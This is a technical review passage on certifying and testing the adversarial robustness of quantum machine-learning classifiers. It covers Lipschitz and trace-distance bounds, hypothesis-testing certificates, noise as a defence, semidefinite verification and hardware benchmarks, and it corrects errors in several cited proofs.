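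A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function can change per unit change in its input. If M is the quantity measured at the end of the circuit and f(x) is its average value, Berberich and colleagues prove that

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖₂, with L = 2‖M‖ Σ ‖w_j‖‖H_j‖,

where the norm of a matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue. The proof adds up how fast each gate can move the state vector as x changes. Since the trace distance between two pure states is at most the l_2 distance between their vectors, the same argument gives

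T ≤ (Σ ‖w_j‖‖H_j‖)‖δ‖₂.

This bound covers circuits that load the data repeatedly with other gates in between, for which the simple product formula fails, but it can be very loose. For plain angle encoding of d pixels, it gives T ≤ (πd/2)‖δ‖₂, which is d times the bound derived above, because its derivation assumes the worst case, in which the effects of separate pixels all add up.

L depends on the weights w_j but not on the constants θ_j, so training cannot change L if the encoding is fixed. Berberich and colleagues therefore train the weights and add a penalty λ Σ ‖w_j‖²‖H_j‖² to the training loss, where λ controls the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping L small.

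They tested this on points in a square of side 2, labeled by whether they lie inside a circle that covers half the area. They trained a circuit with three qubits and three layers on 200 points. To measure robustness, they tried 200 random perturbations within an l_∞ limit for each of 1,000 test points and recorded the worst case.

With λ = 0.5, the bound L was 3.67. This model was less accurate on clean data than the one trained without a penalty, but more accurate under larger perturbations. The model with λ = 0.2 was more accurate than the unpenalised one at almost every perturbation size. In a separate test on 10,000 clean points, accuracy was highest at λ = 0.15, and stronger penalties made the model too inflexible to fit the circle.

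In this experiment f is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. With L = 3.67, a point with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 must keep its label under any change with l_2 norm below 0.8/3.67, or about 0.22.

A model with a fixed encoding did worst under large perturbations, and penalising its other circuit parameters left L unchanged. The fixed model also fitted the circle poorly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a trainable encoding. Berberich and colleagues rescaled the fixed model's inputs from [−1, 1] to [−π, π] before encoding them, which caused part of its sensitivity.

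### Adversarial training and the choice of encoding

Adversarial training fits a classifier to perturbed examples to help it withstand attacks, but it often leaves a large generalisation gap, meaning that the classifier performs much better on attacked training data than on attacked test data. Georgiou and colleagues derive upper bounds on this gap for a classical attacker, who changes the data within an l_p budget, and for a quantum attacker, who changes the state within a Schatten p-norm budget. For p = 1, the Schatten norm is the trace norm, which equals 2T for the difference between the original and perturbed states.

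Their bound equals the bound for ordinary training plus a term that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. For a classical attacker, when the largest absolute eigenvalue of the measured quantity M is bounded, this term is proportional to the dimension N times the largest trace norm of the difference between two encoded states that the l_p budget allows. The bound therefore depends directly on the conversion from l_p to trace distance.

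For amplitude encoding, the extra term grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels when the relative size of the perturbation stays fixed. For angle encoding, Georgiou and colleagues conclude that the term vanishes as the number of pixels grows, so adversarial training on large enough images would need almost no more data than ordinary training. Their proof for angle encoding contains an error.

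The proof needs the difference between two encoding circuits, each of which is a tensor product of one gate per pixel, but it uses the product of the single-pixel differences instead. The two are not equal. If only one pixel changes, all the other differences are zero, so the product is zero even though the state has changed.

The proof encodes each input x as cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩. For 20 inputs that each change by 0.3, it bounds the trace norm by 2 × 0.3^20, or about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, but the exact value is 1.83 (a trace distance of 0.92). With the correct value, the extra term grows exponentially with the number of inputs instead of vanishing. The proof therefore does not support the claim that the gap disappears. This does not mean the true gap grows, because an upper bound can be far too high.

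Their simulations do show the pattern they predicted. They trained on 20 points from two Gaussian distributions, using fast gradient sign attacks with an l_∞ budget of 0.3. As the number of inputs grew, the generalisation gaps with and without an attacker converged for angle encoding, but for amplitude encoding they moved apart and then levelled off. The angle result may hold more widely, but it needs another explanation.

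The result for quantum attackers does not use the faulty step. Since these attackers act after the encoding, the extra term depends on the encoding only through the dimension N. That term can grow exponentially with the number of pixels for angle encoding, where N = 2^d, but at most quadratically for amplitude encoding, where N is close to d. For ten pixels, N is 1,024 with angle encoding and 16 with amplitude encoding.

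Georgiou and colleagues also tested quantum attacks on three-qubit amplitude-encoded states. The attacks had a Schatten ∞-norm budget of up to 0.01, which keeps the trace distance T at or below 0.04. The generalisation gap grew with the budget and was smaller when noise had mixed the states.

### Which budget to state

An l_p budget is the natural choice when the attacker changes classical data. It also lets researchers compare classifiers with different encodings, or a quantum classifier with a classical one, on the same attacks, whereas giving two encodings the same budget in T would allow very different changes to the images. For readers to convert an l_p budget into T, a paper needs to report the encoding, the scale of any rotation angles, the preprocessing and the number of features left after it. For amplitude encoding, it also needs to report the norms of the images.

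If the attacker or the noise acts on the quantum state, the budget should be in trace distance, T. Inputs that are quantum from the start may have no classical data vector for an l_p norm to measure.

When an attacker can change the classical data and noise can also move the encoded state, the triangle inequality bounds the total trace distance by the sum of the distances each can cause. For example, if an attacker changes each pixel of a 16-pixel angle-encoded image by up to 0.05, the state moves by at most 0.31 in trace distance. If noise then moves the state by up to T = 0.05, the total is at most 0.36, so a classifier with a certified radius of 0.4 keeps its label.

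## Certifying a radius from the outcome probabilities

The certified radius of an input is a distance from its clean state ρ within which no altered state σ can get a different label. Computing it requires only the probabilities p_A and p_B of the most likely and second most likely labels on ρ.

### The margin bound

No label's probability can change by more than T = T(ρ,σ), as shown earlier. The simplest certificate follows in three lines:

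1. Label A has probability at least p_A − T on the altered state.
2. Every other label has probability at most p_B + T.
3. If T < (p_A − p_B)/2, then p_A − T > p_B + T, so A is still the most likely label.

Weber and colleagues call this the Hölder duality bound, after the inequality they use to prove it, and note that Guan and colleagues found it independently. It holds for pure and mixed states and for any number of labels.

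With more than two labels, the radius depends on the runner-up's probability as well as p_A. Suppose p_A = 0.7. If a single other label has the remaining 0.3, the radius is 0.2. If three other labels have 0.1 each, the radius is 0.3, because the attacker has to raise one of them further.

### A second bound, from hypothesis testing

The margin bound assumes that the classifier might use the measurement that best distinguishes ρ from σ. But that measurement may not give label A the known probability p_A on the clean state, in which case the classifier cannot be using it. Weber and colleagues account for this with quantum hypothesis testing.

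Suppose a tester knows the states ρ and σ, receives one of them, and raises an alarm if it seems to be σ. The tester can raise a false alarm on ρ or miss σ. Among all measurements whose false alarm rate is at most some limit, one has the lowest miss rate.

A classifier can serve as such a test if we treat every label other than A as an alarm. Its false alarm rate is then 1 − p_A, and its miss rate is the probability that σ still gets label A. If even the best test with this false alarm rate misses σ more than half the time, then so does every classifier with this p_A, and A remains the majority label for σ.

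With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the condition has a simple form for pure states. The label cannot change if

F(ρ,σ) > ½ + √(p_A(1 − p_A)).

Weber and colleagues derive this from the eigenvectors of the best test, but a geometric argument gives the same result. We can treat label A as a subspace of state vectors, adding extra qubits if necessary, so that p_A is the squared cosine of the angle between the clean vector and the subspace. For p_A = 0.9, this angle is 18.4 degrees. The labels tie at 45 degrees, so the attacker has to rotate the vector by at least 26.6 degrees. The fidelity threshold is the squared cosine of 26.6 degrees, or 0.8, and the trace distance is the sine of the same angle, or 0.447.

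The fidelity condition also holds for mixed states, because any two mixed states can be described as parts of two pure states on a larger system, with the same fidelity between the pure states as between the mixed ones. The classifier acts only on the original system.

For any p_A and p_B, the same geometry gives the condition

F > ½[1 + √(p_A p_B) + √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B))],

which is a simpler way to write Weber and colleagues' general formula. They prove that it is the best possible condition on fidelity when p_A + p_B = 1, and leave open whether their hypothesis-testing condition is optimal when the two probabilities sum to less than 1.

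### One qubit, two kinds of attacker

Suppose a classifier measures whether a qubit is 0 or 1, and the clean state is pure with Bloch vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). The probability of outcome 0 is (1 + 0.8)/2, so p_A = 0.9. The decision boundary is the horizontal disk through the centre of the Bloch ball. Trace distance is half the distance in the ball, so we can find the nearest boundary states directly:

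| Attacker may use | Nearest boundary state | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed states | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Pure states only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.447 | 0.80 |

The margin bound, (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.40, is tight for an attacker who can use mixed states, because they can move straight down through the ball and reach the boundary at exactly that distance. An attacker limited to pure states has to stay on the surface, and for them the hypothesis-testing bound is tight.

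Neither bound implies the other. The mixed state (0.6, 0, 0.1) is at T = 0.35 from the clean state, so the margin bound certifies it, but its fidelity of 0.72 is too low for the fidelity condition. The pure state in the same vertical plane, tilted 86 degrees from the vertical, is at T = 0.416, too far for the margin bound, but its fidelity of 0.827 is high enough for the fidelity condition to certify it.

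Weber and colleagues describe the margin bound as stricter than necessary and their own condition as tighter. This is correct if the attacker can use only pure states, and also for the full hypothesis test, which considers a specific pair of states instead of just the distance between them. With two labels, the full test certifies every state that either simple bound certifies. But if the attacker can use mixed states, no radius in trace distance can be larger than the margin bound, because the state (0.6, 0, 0) ties the labels at that distance.

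The same limit applies with more than two labels. Suppose a classifier measures a mixture of three basis states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving 0.1 of the probability from the first state to the second creates a tie at trace distance T = 0.1, half the original gap between their probabilities.

Weber and colleagues also give a trace distance bound for a pure clean state and a mixed altered one:

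T < δ(1 − √(1 − δ²)).

The published formula for δ is missing a square root. The proof defines δ as the pure-state radius, which is 0.447 in this example, but the published formula gives 0.566. The certified radius is 0.047 with the correct δ and 0.099 with the published one. Both are far below the margin bound of 0.40, so there is no reason to use either radius. The paper asks how far the certified radius could be improved. For two labels, the one-qubit example shows that it can be raised to the margin bound but no higher.

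### How much the second bound adds

For two labels, the pure-state radius is (√p_A − √(1 − p_A))/√2. It exceeds the margin radius by a factor of at most √2:

| p_A | Margin radius | Pure-state radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.259 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.447 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

The gain is negligible for uncertain inputs, which are the easiest targets. It is substantial only when the classifier is already confident.

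When the noise is known, the fidelity condition can certify a much smaller range of strengths than the margin bound. Phase damping of strength γ, for example, multiplies the off-diagonal entries of a qubit's density matrix by √(1 − γ). Weber and colleagues derive a limit on γ from the fidelity condition and describe it as tight. For the input |+⟩ with p_A = 0.9, that limit is 0.64. But the noise moves this state by a trace distance of only T = ½(1 − √(1 − γ)), so the margin bound allows γ up to 0.96.

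The full hypothesis test allows slightly more, about 0.988. The worst classifier consistent with p_A = 0.9 gives label A nine times in ten when the qubit is measured as "plus", and never otherwise. Its label changes only when the probability of "plus" falls below 0.556. The fidelity threshold is tight because some pair of states with that fidelity can get different labels, but |+⟩ and its damped version are not such a pair.

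A state can fail the certificate and still keep its label. In the earlier one-qubit example from Weber and colleagues, the attacker's state is 60 degrees from the clean state |0⟩, and p_A is 0.9. The best test misses this state only 44 percent of the time, so the certificate fails. They say their example classifier gives the two states different labels, but with the measurement axis they specify, the attacker's state keeps the original label with probability 0.83. The label would change if the measurement axis were tilted directly away from the attacker's state.

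### How many copies a certificate needs

In practice, p_A has to be estimated from measurements. Weber and colleagues classify many copies of the state, take the most frequent label, and subtract a safety allowance from its frequency. With M copies and a failure probability of Δ, the allowance is

√(ln(1/Δ)/(2M)).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, so it gives a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most frequent class. If this bound is above ½, it serves as p_A, and p_B is set to 1 − p_A. Otherwise, no certificate is issued.

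Suppose label A occurs in 90 percent of the runs and Δ is 0.001:

| Copies | Lower limit on p_A | Margin radius | Pure-state radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.220 |
| 1,000 | 0.841 | 0.341 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.420 |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.447 |

With a thousand copies, sampling error reduces the certified radius by more than the pure-state bound increases it. Reducing the allowance for sampling error to 0.01 takes about 35,000 copies under Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality is conservative when p_A is near 0.9, and a calculation based on the binomial distribution shows that about 8,600 copies are enough.

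The method can certify a radius only if the allowance is smaller than the amount by which the observed frequency exceeds ½. This takes 22 copies at a frequency of 0.9, but more than 8,600 at 0.52. The method also cannot certify an input with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, although the margin bound gives it a radius of 0.1. Certifying that input requires a separate upper limit on p_B.

The calculation assumes independent, identically prepared copies, so it doesn't cover the coordinated attacks described earlier.

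The certificate also works in reverse, because distance is symmetric. Suppose a user has only a noisy state but knows that its fidelity to the intended clean state is at least 0.95. If the classifier assigns a label to the noisy state with probability above 0.718, it must assign the same label to the clean state.

Weber and colleagues summarise robustness over a test set with certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius covers the chosen perturbation budget. A misclassified input doesn't count, however large its radius.

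### Does depolarising noise protect a classifier?

Du and colleagues propose using a quantum computer's own noise as a defence. Depolarising noise of strength p replaces the state with the maximally mixed state with probability p, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They derive a certified radius that grows with p, and conclude that noise improves robustness.

Their argument uses differential privacy, a concept developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record has little effect on the probability of any output. In the quantum version they use, the inputs are two states within trace distance T, and no outcome may be more than R times as likely for one state as for the other. (They write R as e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget.) For depolarising noise,

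R = 1 + D(1 − p)T/p,

where D is the dimension of the measured part of the system, or 2 if the classifier measures one qubit. The noise gives every outcome a minimum probability, which limits how much a small change in the state can multiply it.

An attacker can divide the probability of the leading label by at most R and multiply the runner-up's by at most R. The label is therefore safe if the leading label is more than R² times as likely as the runner-up. With two labels and a one-qubit measurement, this becomes

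T < [p/(2(1 − p))] × [√(p_A/(1 − p_A)) − 1],

where p_A is the probability after the noise.

The formula gives a valid guarantee, but it does not show that noise makes the classifier more robust. Depolarising noise moves both label probabilities towards ½ and multiplies the gap between them by 1 − p, so the more probable label stays the same. Du and colleagues themselves show that the noisy and noiseless classifiers give every state the same label if the probabilities are known exactly. The two classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples.

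We can check this with a noiseless classifier that has p_A = 0.9 on a pure qubit state:

| Noise p | p_A after noise | Privacy radius | Margin radius | Hypothesis-testing radius, pure states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | None | 0.40 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.082 | 0.40 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.264 | 0.40 | 0.447 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.376 | 0.40 | 0.415 |

The margin radius stays at 0.40 because the noise shrinks the gap between the label probabilities and the trace distance between states by the same factor. The privacy radius grows with the noise, because the privacy method cannot certify a radius without it, and approaches 0.40 but never exceeds it.

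The last column uses Weber and colleagues' version of the hypothesis-testing bound for depolarised qubits. It is the best of the three bounds, but noise never increases it. Heavy noise lowers it because the probabilities no longer rule out some classifiers with a built-in bias towards one label.

Weber and colleagues nevertheless say that depolarising noise can enhance their bound. They vary the noise strength p while holding the post-noise value of p_A fixed. If p_A is still 0.9 after noise of strength 0.1, the margin radius is 0.444, compared with 0.40 for p_A = 0.9 without noise. But the noiseless classifier must then have had p_A = 0.944, which already gives a radius of 0.444.

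Du and colleagues' experiment shows the same thing. They trained a classifier to distinguish two species of iris flower from measurements of the flowers, using amplitude encoding. For one test flower, the noiseless classifier gave the correct label a probability of 58.92 percent. They then tried three combinations of noise and perturbation budget:

| Noise p | Budget in T | Privacy bound certifies it? | Margin bound certifies it? | Result of the attack |
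|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | Label kept |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | No | Yes | Label kept |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No | No | Label changed |

The margin radius for this flower is 0.089 at every noise level, including zero. It covers both cases in which the label survived.

Noise also increases the number of copies needed for a certificate. It multiplies the gap between the labels' probabilities by 1 − p, so finding the leading label takes about 1/(1 − p)² times as many copies, or four times as many at p = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at p = 0.9.

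The proof in Du and colleagues' preprint that noise leaves labels unchanged assumes that the maximally mixed state gives every label the same probability. This assumption fails for the quantum kernel classifier in the same paper, which assigns label 0 only if every qubit is measured as 0. With ten qubits, the maximally mixed state gives that result less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the noiseless probability of label 0 is 0.9, noise of strength p = 0.5 reduces it to about 0.45 and changes the label even without an attacker. At p = 0.3 the label stays the same, but its margin radius falls from 0.40 to about 0.19.

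*Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* (2026) takes a different approach to finding a quantum source of protection, using tools from many-body physics. In certain scenarios, it guarantees robustness against "classically-armed adversaries". The certificates in this section are broader in that respect, since they cover every attacker who stays within the radius.

### Randomised smoothing on classical data

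An ordinary neural network returns the same label every time it is given the same image, so there is no p_A below 1 from which to calculate a radius. Randomised smoothing creates one by classifying many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and taking the most frequent label. Weber and colleagues point out that a quantum classifier already has outcome probabilities, so it can be certified without added noise.

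The hypothesis-testing argument also works for Gaussian noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and δ the attacker's change. The tester now has to distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x + δ. The best test measures how far the noisy image lies in the direction of δ and raises an alarm beyond some threshold. With a false alarm rate of 1 − p_A, it misses the altered image with probability

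Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/s),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is above ½ when ‖δ‖₂ < sΦ⁻¹(p_A). For p_A = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the certified l_2 radius is 0.64.

Unlike depolarising noise, Gaussian noise can change the predicted label. It replaces the original classifier with one that returns the label the original most often assigns to noisy copies of the image, and the certificate applies only to this new classifier. More noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also obscures the image, which can lower p_A or make the predicted label wrong.

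| | Certificate in trace distance | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The quantum classifier itself | A noisy vote by the original classifier |
| Source of the probabilities | Quantum measurement | Added Gaussian noise |
| Distance | T between states | l_2 between data vectors |
| Radius as p_A approaches 1 | 0.5, or 0.707 for pure attacks | Grows without limit |
| Cost of each repetition | A new copy of the state | Another run on the same file |

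Du and colleagues claim an advantage over a related classical defence that adds Laplace noise inside a neural network. The classical defence's l_2 radius depends on how strongly the noised layer responds to changes in the input, which is often hard to calculate. For a classifier with a polynomial kernel of degree n, the classical radius they derive shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while their quantum radius doesn't depend on n.

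This independence comes from trace distance, not from the noise, and the margin bound has it too. For classical data, the dependence on the model enters through the encoding. Du and colleagues make the comparison using amplitude encoding of vectors of length 1, but an algebra error in their conversion leads them to state that T is at least the l_2 distance between the vectors. As the previous section showed, T is at most that distance. The correct inequality still supports their argument, because it means a certificate in T also covers every change to the data of the same l_2 size.

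## Finding the exact radius and testing with attacks

The certificates in the previous section use only the outcome probabilities on the clean state, so they must hold for every classifier that could produce those probabilities. If we know the classifier's channel and measurement, we can compute the exact robustness radius, which is the distance from the clean state to the nearest state with another label. If the classifier is unknown or too large for that calculation, we can attack it instead. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

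### The nearest misclassified state

Let A be the label of the clean state ρ, and c another label. To find the nearest state for which c is at least as likely as A, minimise Tr P over the matrices P and σ, subject to:

- P ≥ 0 and P ≥ ρ − σ
- σ ≥ 0 and Tr σ = 1
- Tr[M_c E(σ)] ≥ Tr[M_A E(σ)]

Here X ≥ Y means that X − Y has no negative eigenvalues. The second line makes σ a density matrix, and the third puts σ on or beyond the decision boundary. The first line makes the smallest possible Tr P equal to the trace distance. In the basis of eigenvectors of ρ − σ, each diagonal entry of P must be at least 0 and at least the matching eigenvalue, so Tr P is at least the sum of the positive eigenvalues, which is T. With more than two labels, we solve the problem once for each c and keep the smallest answer.

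This problem is a semidefinite program, meaning that its objective is linear and its constraints are linear apart from the conditions on eigenvalues. It is convex, so a mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed. If c is at least as likely as A for both σ₁ and σ₂, the same is true of any mixture of them, because channels and measurements are linear in the density matrix. A solver therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum. It also returns a state σ that is an adversarial example or lies right next to one.

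The toy classifier from the background section gives |+⟩ the label "plus" with probability 0.9, so the margin bound certifies a radius of 0.4. The semidefinite program gives 0.5. The nearest state on the boundary is the output of the faulty source, (0.5, 0; 0, 0.5), and the optimal P is half the density matrix of |+⟩. The margin bound is smaller because it does not account for the classifier's noise shrinking the attacker's change by a fifth.

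### Neural networks and pure-state attackers

For an image classifier, the corresponding problem is to find the smallest ‖δ‖_p for which x + δ gets a different label. The norm is convex, but the set of misclassified images usually isn't, since the average of two misclassified images may get the right label. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such a network is linear once we fix which units are on, but a hundred units can have up to 2^100 on-off patterns. Guan and Ying note that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that did this efficiently in every case could also be used to efficiently solve many other problems believed to be hard.

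This comparison is too favorable to quantum classifiers, because the two results measure problem size differently. The semidefinite program takes polynomial time in the dimension N, but N = 2^n for n qubits, so N doubles with every added qubit. Guan and colleagues give a worst-case running time that grows as N^6.5, which means each added qubit multiplies it by about 90.

If the attacker can use only pure states, the problem is no longer convex, because a mixture of two different pure states is not pure. Guan and colleagues rewrite this version as a quadratically constrained quadratic program, a class of problems that is NP-hard in general. They leave open whether this form has an efficient algorithm.

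If the clean state is pure, the convex program for infidelity also gives the right minimum for attackers limited to pure states, and the square root of that minimum is the smallest T they need. For the toy classifier, these values are 0.5 and 0.707. By the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, for any mixed state and any two measurable quantities, some pure state has the same two average values. Here the quantities are the overlap with the clean state and the difference between the probabilities of A and c, so for every mixed state on the boundary, some pure state on the boundary has the same fidelity with the clean state. The argument doesn't extend to attackers who must use encoded data, because the pure state the theorem guarantees may not encode any data.

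### Guan, Fang and Ying's verification method

Guan and colleagues minimise infidelity instead of trace distance, partly because classification uses many copies of the state. This is also a semidefinite program. Before solving it, they apply a quick test that needs only the two largest outcome probabilities. The label cannot change if

1 − F(ρ,σ) < (√p_A − √p_B)²/2.

The proof has three steps:

1. List the square roots of all the outcome probabilities for the clean state. Their squares sum to 1, so the list is a vector of length 1. Do the same for the altered state.
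2. The squared inner product of the two vectors is at least F(ρ,σ), because neither the channel nor the measurement can reduce fidelity.
3. To find the nearest vector in which A and B tie, replace √p_A and √p_B with their average and rescale to length 1. Its squared inner product with the clean vector is 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²/2. If F is larger than this, the altered state cannot have reached a tie.

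The quick bound is the same as Weber and colleagues' fidelity condition when there are two labels, but it can certify a larger infidelity when there are more. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it certifies an infidelity of 0.0127, while their condition gives 0.0105, so their condition is not optimal in this case.

The quick bound can still be far below the exact radius. For the toy classifier, the bound is 0.2, while the exact infidelity radius is 0.5. Guan and colleagues therefore use the bound as a filter and run the slower exact search only on the states that fail it.

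They tested four classifiers on simulated data. The first sorts single-qubit states into two groups. The second recognises a phase of matter from six-qubit ground states, and the third detects whether a six-qubit cluster state (a standard entangled state) has been "excited" by a large rotation of one qubit. The fourth distinguishes handwritten 3s from 6s, using 16×16 images that amplitude encoding turns into eight-qubit states. The table gives the robust accuracy, which is the share of training states with no adversarial example within the budget:

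| Task | Infidelity budget | Quick bound | Full search | Time, quick and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single qubits | 0.001 | 88.1% | 90.0% | 0.005 s, 1.3 s |
| Single qubits | 0.004 | 38.3% | 38.9% | 0.005 s, 6.9 s |
| Phases of matter | 0.0004 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 1.5 s, 34 s |
| Cluster states | 0.0004 | 97.9% | 100% | 1.3 s, 365 s |
| Digits 3 and 6 | 0.0004 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 0.08 s, 0.9 s |

The single-qubit classifier does badly because the centres of its two groups are only 0.23 radians apart on the surface of the Bloch ball. The trained boundary passes within an infidelity of about 0.002 of one centre and 0.005 of the other, so a perturbation budget of 0.004 is enough to move most of the first group across the boundary.

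In this case, at a budget of 0.001, 95 of the 800 training states failed the quick test, but the full search found adversarial examples for only 80 of them. The two counts should agree, because the quick bound is exact for a pure qubit and a noiseless one-qubit circuit. The discrepancy most likely comes from the solver's tolerance, which can matter when the budget is this small.

The high percentages for the other tasks are for very small budgets. Guan and colleagues chose budgets to match how accurately hardware can prepare states, not the strength of a deliberate attack. For pure states, an infidelity of 0.0004 is a trace distance of 0.02, which for amplitude-encoded digits allows an l_2 change of about 2 percent of the image's norm. Raising the black background of a digit by 0.05, as in an earlier example, moves the state more than six times as far. The 99.3 percent figure therefore can't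 be compared with a neural network's robust accuracy on MNIST at the usual l_∞ budget of 0.3.

### VeriQR

*VeriQR* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2024) is a software tool that implements this method. It reads circuits in the common OpenQASM file format, lets users add noise, and saves the adversarial examples it finds so that users can retrain the classifier on them.

VeriQR uses infidelity to check local robustness, which concerns the label of one input, and trace distance to check global robustness, which concerns all pairs of inputs. A classifier is globally robust for (ε, δ) if any two states within trace distance ε give outcome distributions at most δ apart in total variation distance. To check this, the tool computes the smallest K for which the distance between the outputs is never more than K times the distance between the inputs.

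Contraction ensures that K is at most 1. The label is safe as long as T < (p_A − p_B)/(2K), so a smaller K gives a larger guaranteed radius. For the toy classifier, K is 0.8 and the bound gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which is the exact radius.

Lin and colleagues report that noise improves global robustness, but their local tests show no benefit. On an eight-qubit classifier of clothing images with an infidelity budget of 0.001, robust accuracy was 97.4 percent without noise and 96.7 percent after they added random noise and bit flips with probability 0.05. The two findings are compatible because noise lowers K but also shrinks the gap between p_A and p_B.

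The local tests went up to eight qubits. For global robustness, a method based on tensor networks (a compressed way to store large quantum circuits) reached 20 qubits, taking between 70 seconds and 77 minutes. The direct method exceeded its two-hour limit at 16 qubits. Wherever both methods finished, the tensor-network method gave a value of K equal to or below the direct method's, in one case 0.860 against 0.885. This error is unsafe because underestimating K overstates the certified radius.

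### The 20-qubit benchmark

*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the quick bound with attacks on real hardware. The experiment used 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip and a circuit with 181 trainable parameters. One task was to distinguish the handwritten letters Q and T from the EMNIST collection, with 169 pixels of each image loaded as rotation angles. The other was to detect excited 20-qubit cluster states. Test accuracy was 96 percent for the letters and 100 percent for the cluster states.

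The fast gradient sign method is expensive on a quantum computer, because estimating the slope for one pixel takes two versions of the circuit, each run many times. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Mask FGSM, which attacks only the inputs that matter most:

1. Measure the slopes for a small set of test inputs and average their absolute values.
2. Keep the inputs with the largest averages. For the letters, the top 15 percent of pixels accounted for about 90 percent of the total slope.
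3. Move each of these inputs by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss, and leave the rest alone.

For the cluster states, they changed the rotation angles of eight neighbouring qubits. The attack's strength is an l_∞ limit on the selected pixels or angles. They raised this limit until the two labels tied, then recorded the infidelity between the clean and altered states. Over ten inputs per task, the infidelity exceeded the quick bound by an average of 0.00296 for the letters and 0.00325 for the cluster states.

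Guan and Ying present these figures as lower and upper bounds on the robustness radius of the input state. Only the lower bound is valid. According to the experiment's supplement, Zhang and colleagues measured the infidelity on the single output qubit. A circuit can reduce infidelity but never increase it, so the input states may have been much further apart. For example, turning eight of the angles by 0.5 radians each moves an ideal cluster state by an infidelity of 0.40, or T = 0.63, even if the output qubit barely changes. The letters have no separate input state to compare, because the circuit loads pixels and applies trained rotations in the same gates.

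The small gap shows that the attacks moved the output qubit to the boundary by almost the shortest route, but not that they found the nearest misclassified input.

Guan and Ying report that adversarial training raised the average certified bound of the least robust fifth of inputs by a factor of 4.2 for the letters and 4.7 for the cluster states. Accuracy on clean letters was 88 percent after this training.

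Zhang and colleagues also found that their quantum classifier had a robustness score more than 64 times that of a small classical network, which they attribute to hardware noise. The score depends on how fast the log-odds of the label change with the perturbation, not on the distance to the decision boundary. Noise can therefore raise the score without moving the boundary, as depolarising noise does when there are two labels.

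Zhang and colleagues' own simulations also do not support the claim that noise made the difference, although the simulated circuits were much smaller than those run on the hardware. In ten noiseless comparisons between quantum and classical models with similar numbers of parameters, each type scored higher five times. Zhang and colleagues contrast the simulated quantum scores, 0.04 to 0.105, with the hardware's 0.33 on the letters after adversarial training. Before that training, the hardware scored 0.0089, lower than every simulated quantum score.

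### Comparing quantum and classical models under attack

In 2020, Sirui Lu, Lu-Ming Duan and Dong-Ling Deng tried several attacks from classical machine learning on simulated quantum classifiers and found them vulnerable, as neural networks are. *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022) extended such attacks to hardware, with both classical and quantum data. Recently, researchers have more often asked whether quantum models resist attacks better than classical ones.

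Several papers test the quantum model with adversarial examples designed for a classical network. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) trained its attack on a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell much further than that of the quantum classifiers, as one would expect when the attack uses the convolutional network's own gradients. The attack is also iterative, and its stated strength is the step size, which does not by itself limit the total change. *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) includes attacks designed for a classical network and attacks designed for the quantum model, both using the fast gradient sign method, which limits the perturbation in l_∞ norm. The quantum model's accuracy on MNIST fell steadily when the attacker used its own gradients. It stayed largely stable under examples made for a classical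 network, but that is weak evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker.

*Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation* (2026) tests a classical neural network with a weaker attack than it uses on a noiseless quantum model. The data are network traffic records reduced to four features, and the l_∞ budget is 0.3. The classical network's accuracy fell from 94.8 to 47.1 percent under transferred attacks, while the noiseless quantum model's fell from 89.5 to 79.0 percent under an attack using its own gradients. A noisy quantum model kept 85.2 percent accuracy.

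These figures come from a single training run, and the noiseless model's accuracy under attack fell below 50 percent in two of seven runs. The noisy model's accuracy was slightly higher under the iterative attack (85.2 percent) than under a single-step attack of the same size (84.3 percent). A well-tuned iterative attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single step, so this one may have missed adversarial examples.

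*Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (2026) also concludes that convolutional networks are more accurate on clean images but more sensitive to attack. It uses four gradient-based attacks at strength 0.3, which for such attacks is normally an l_∞ limit.

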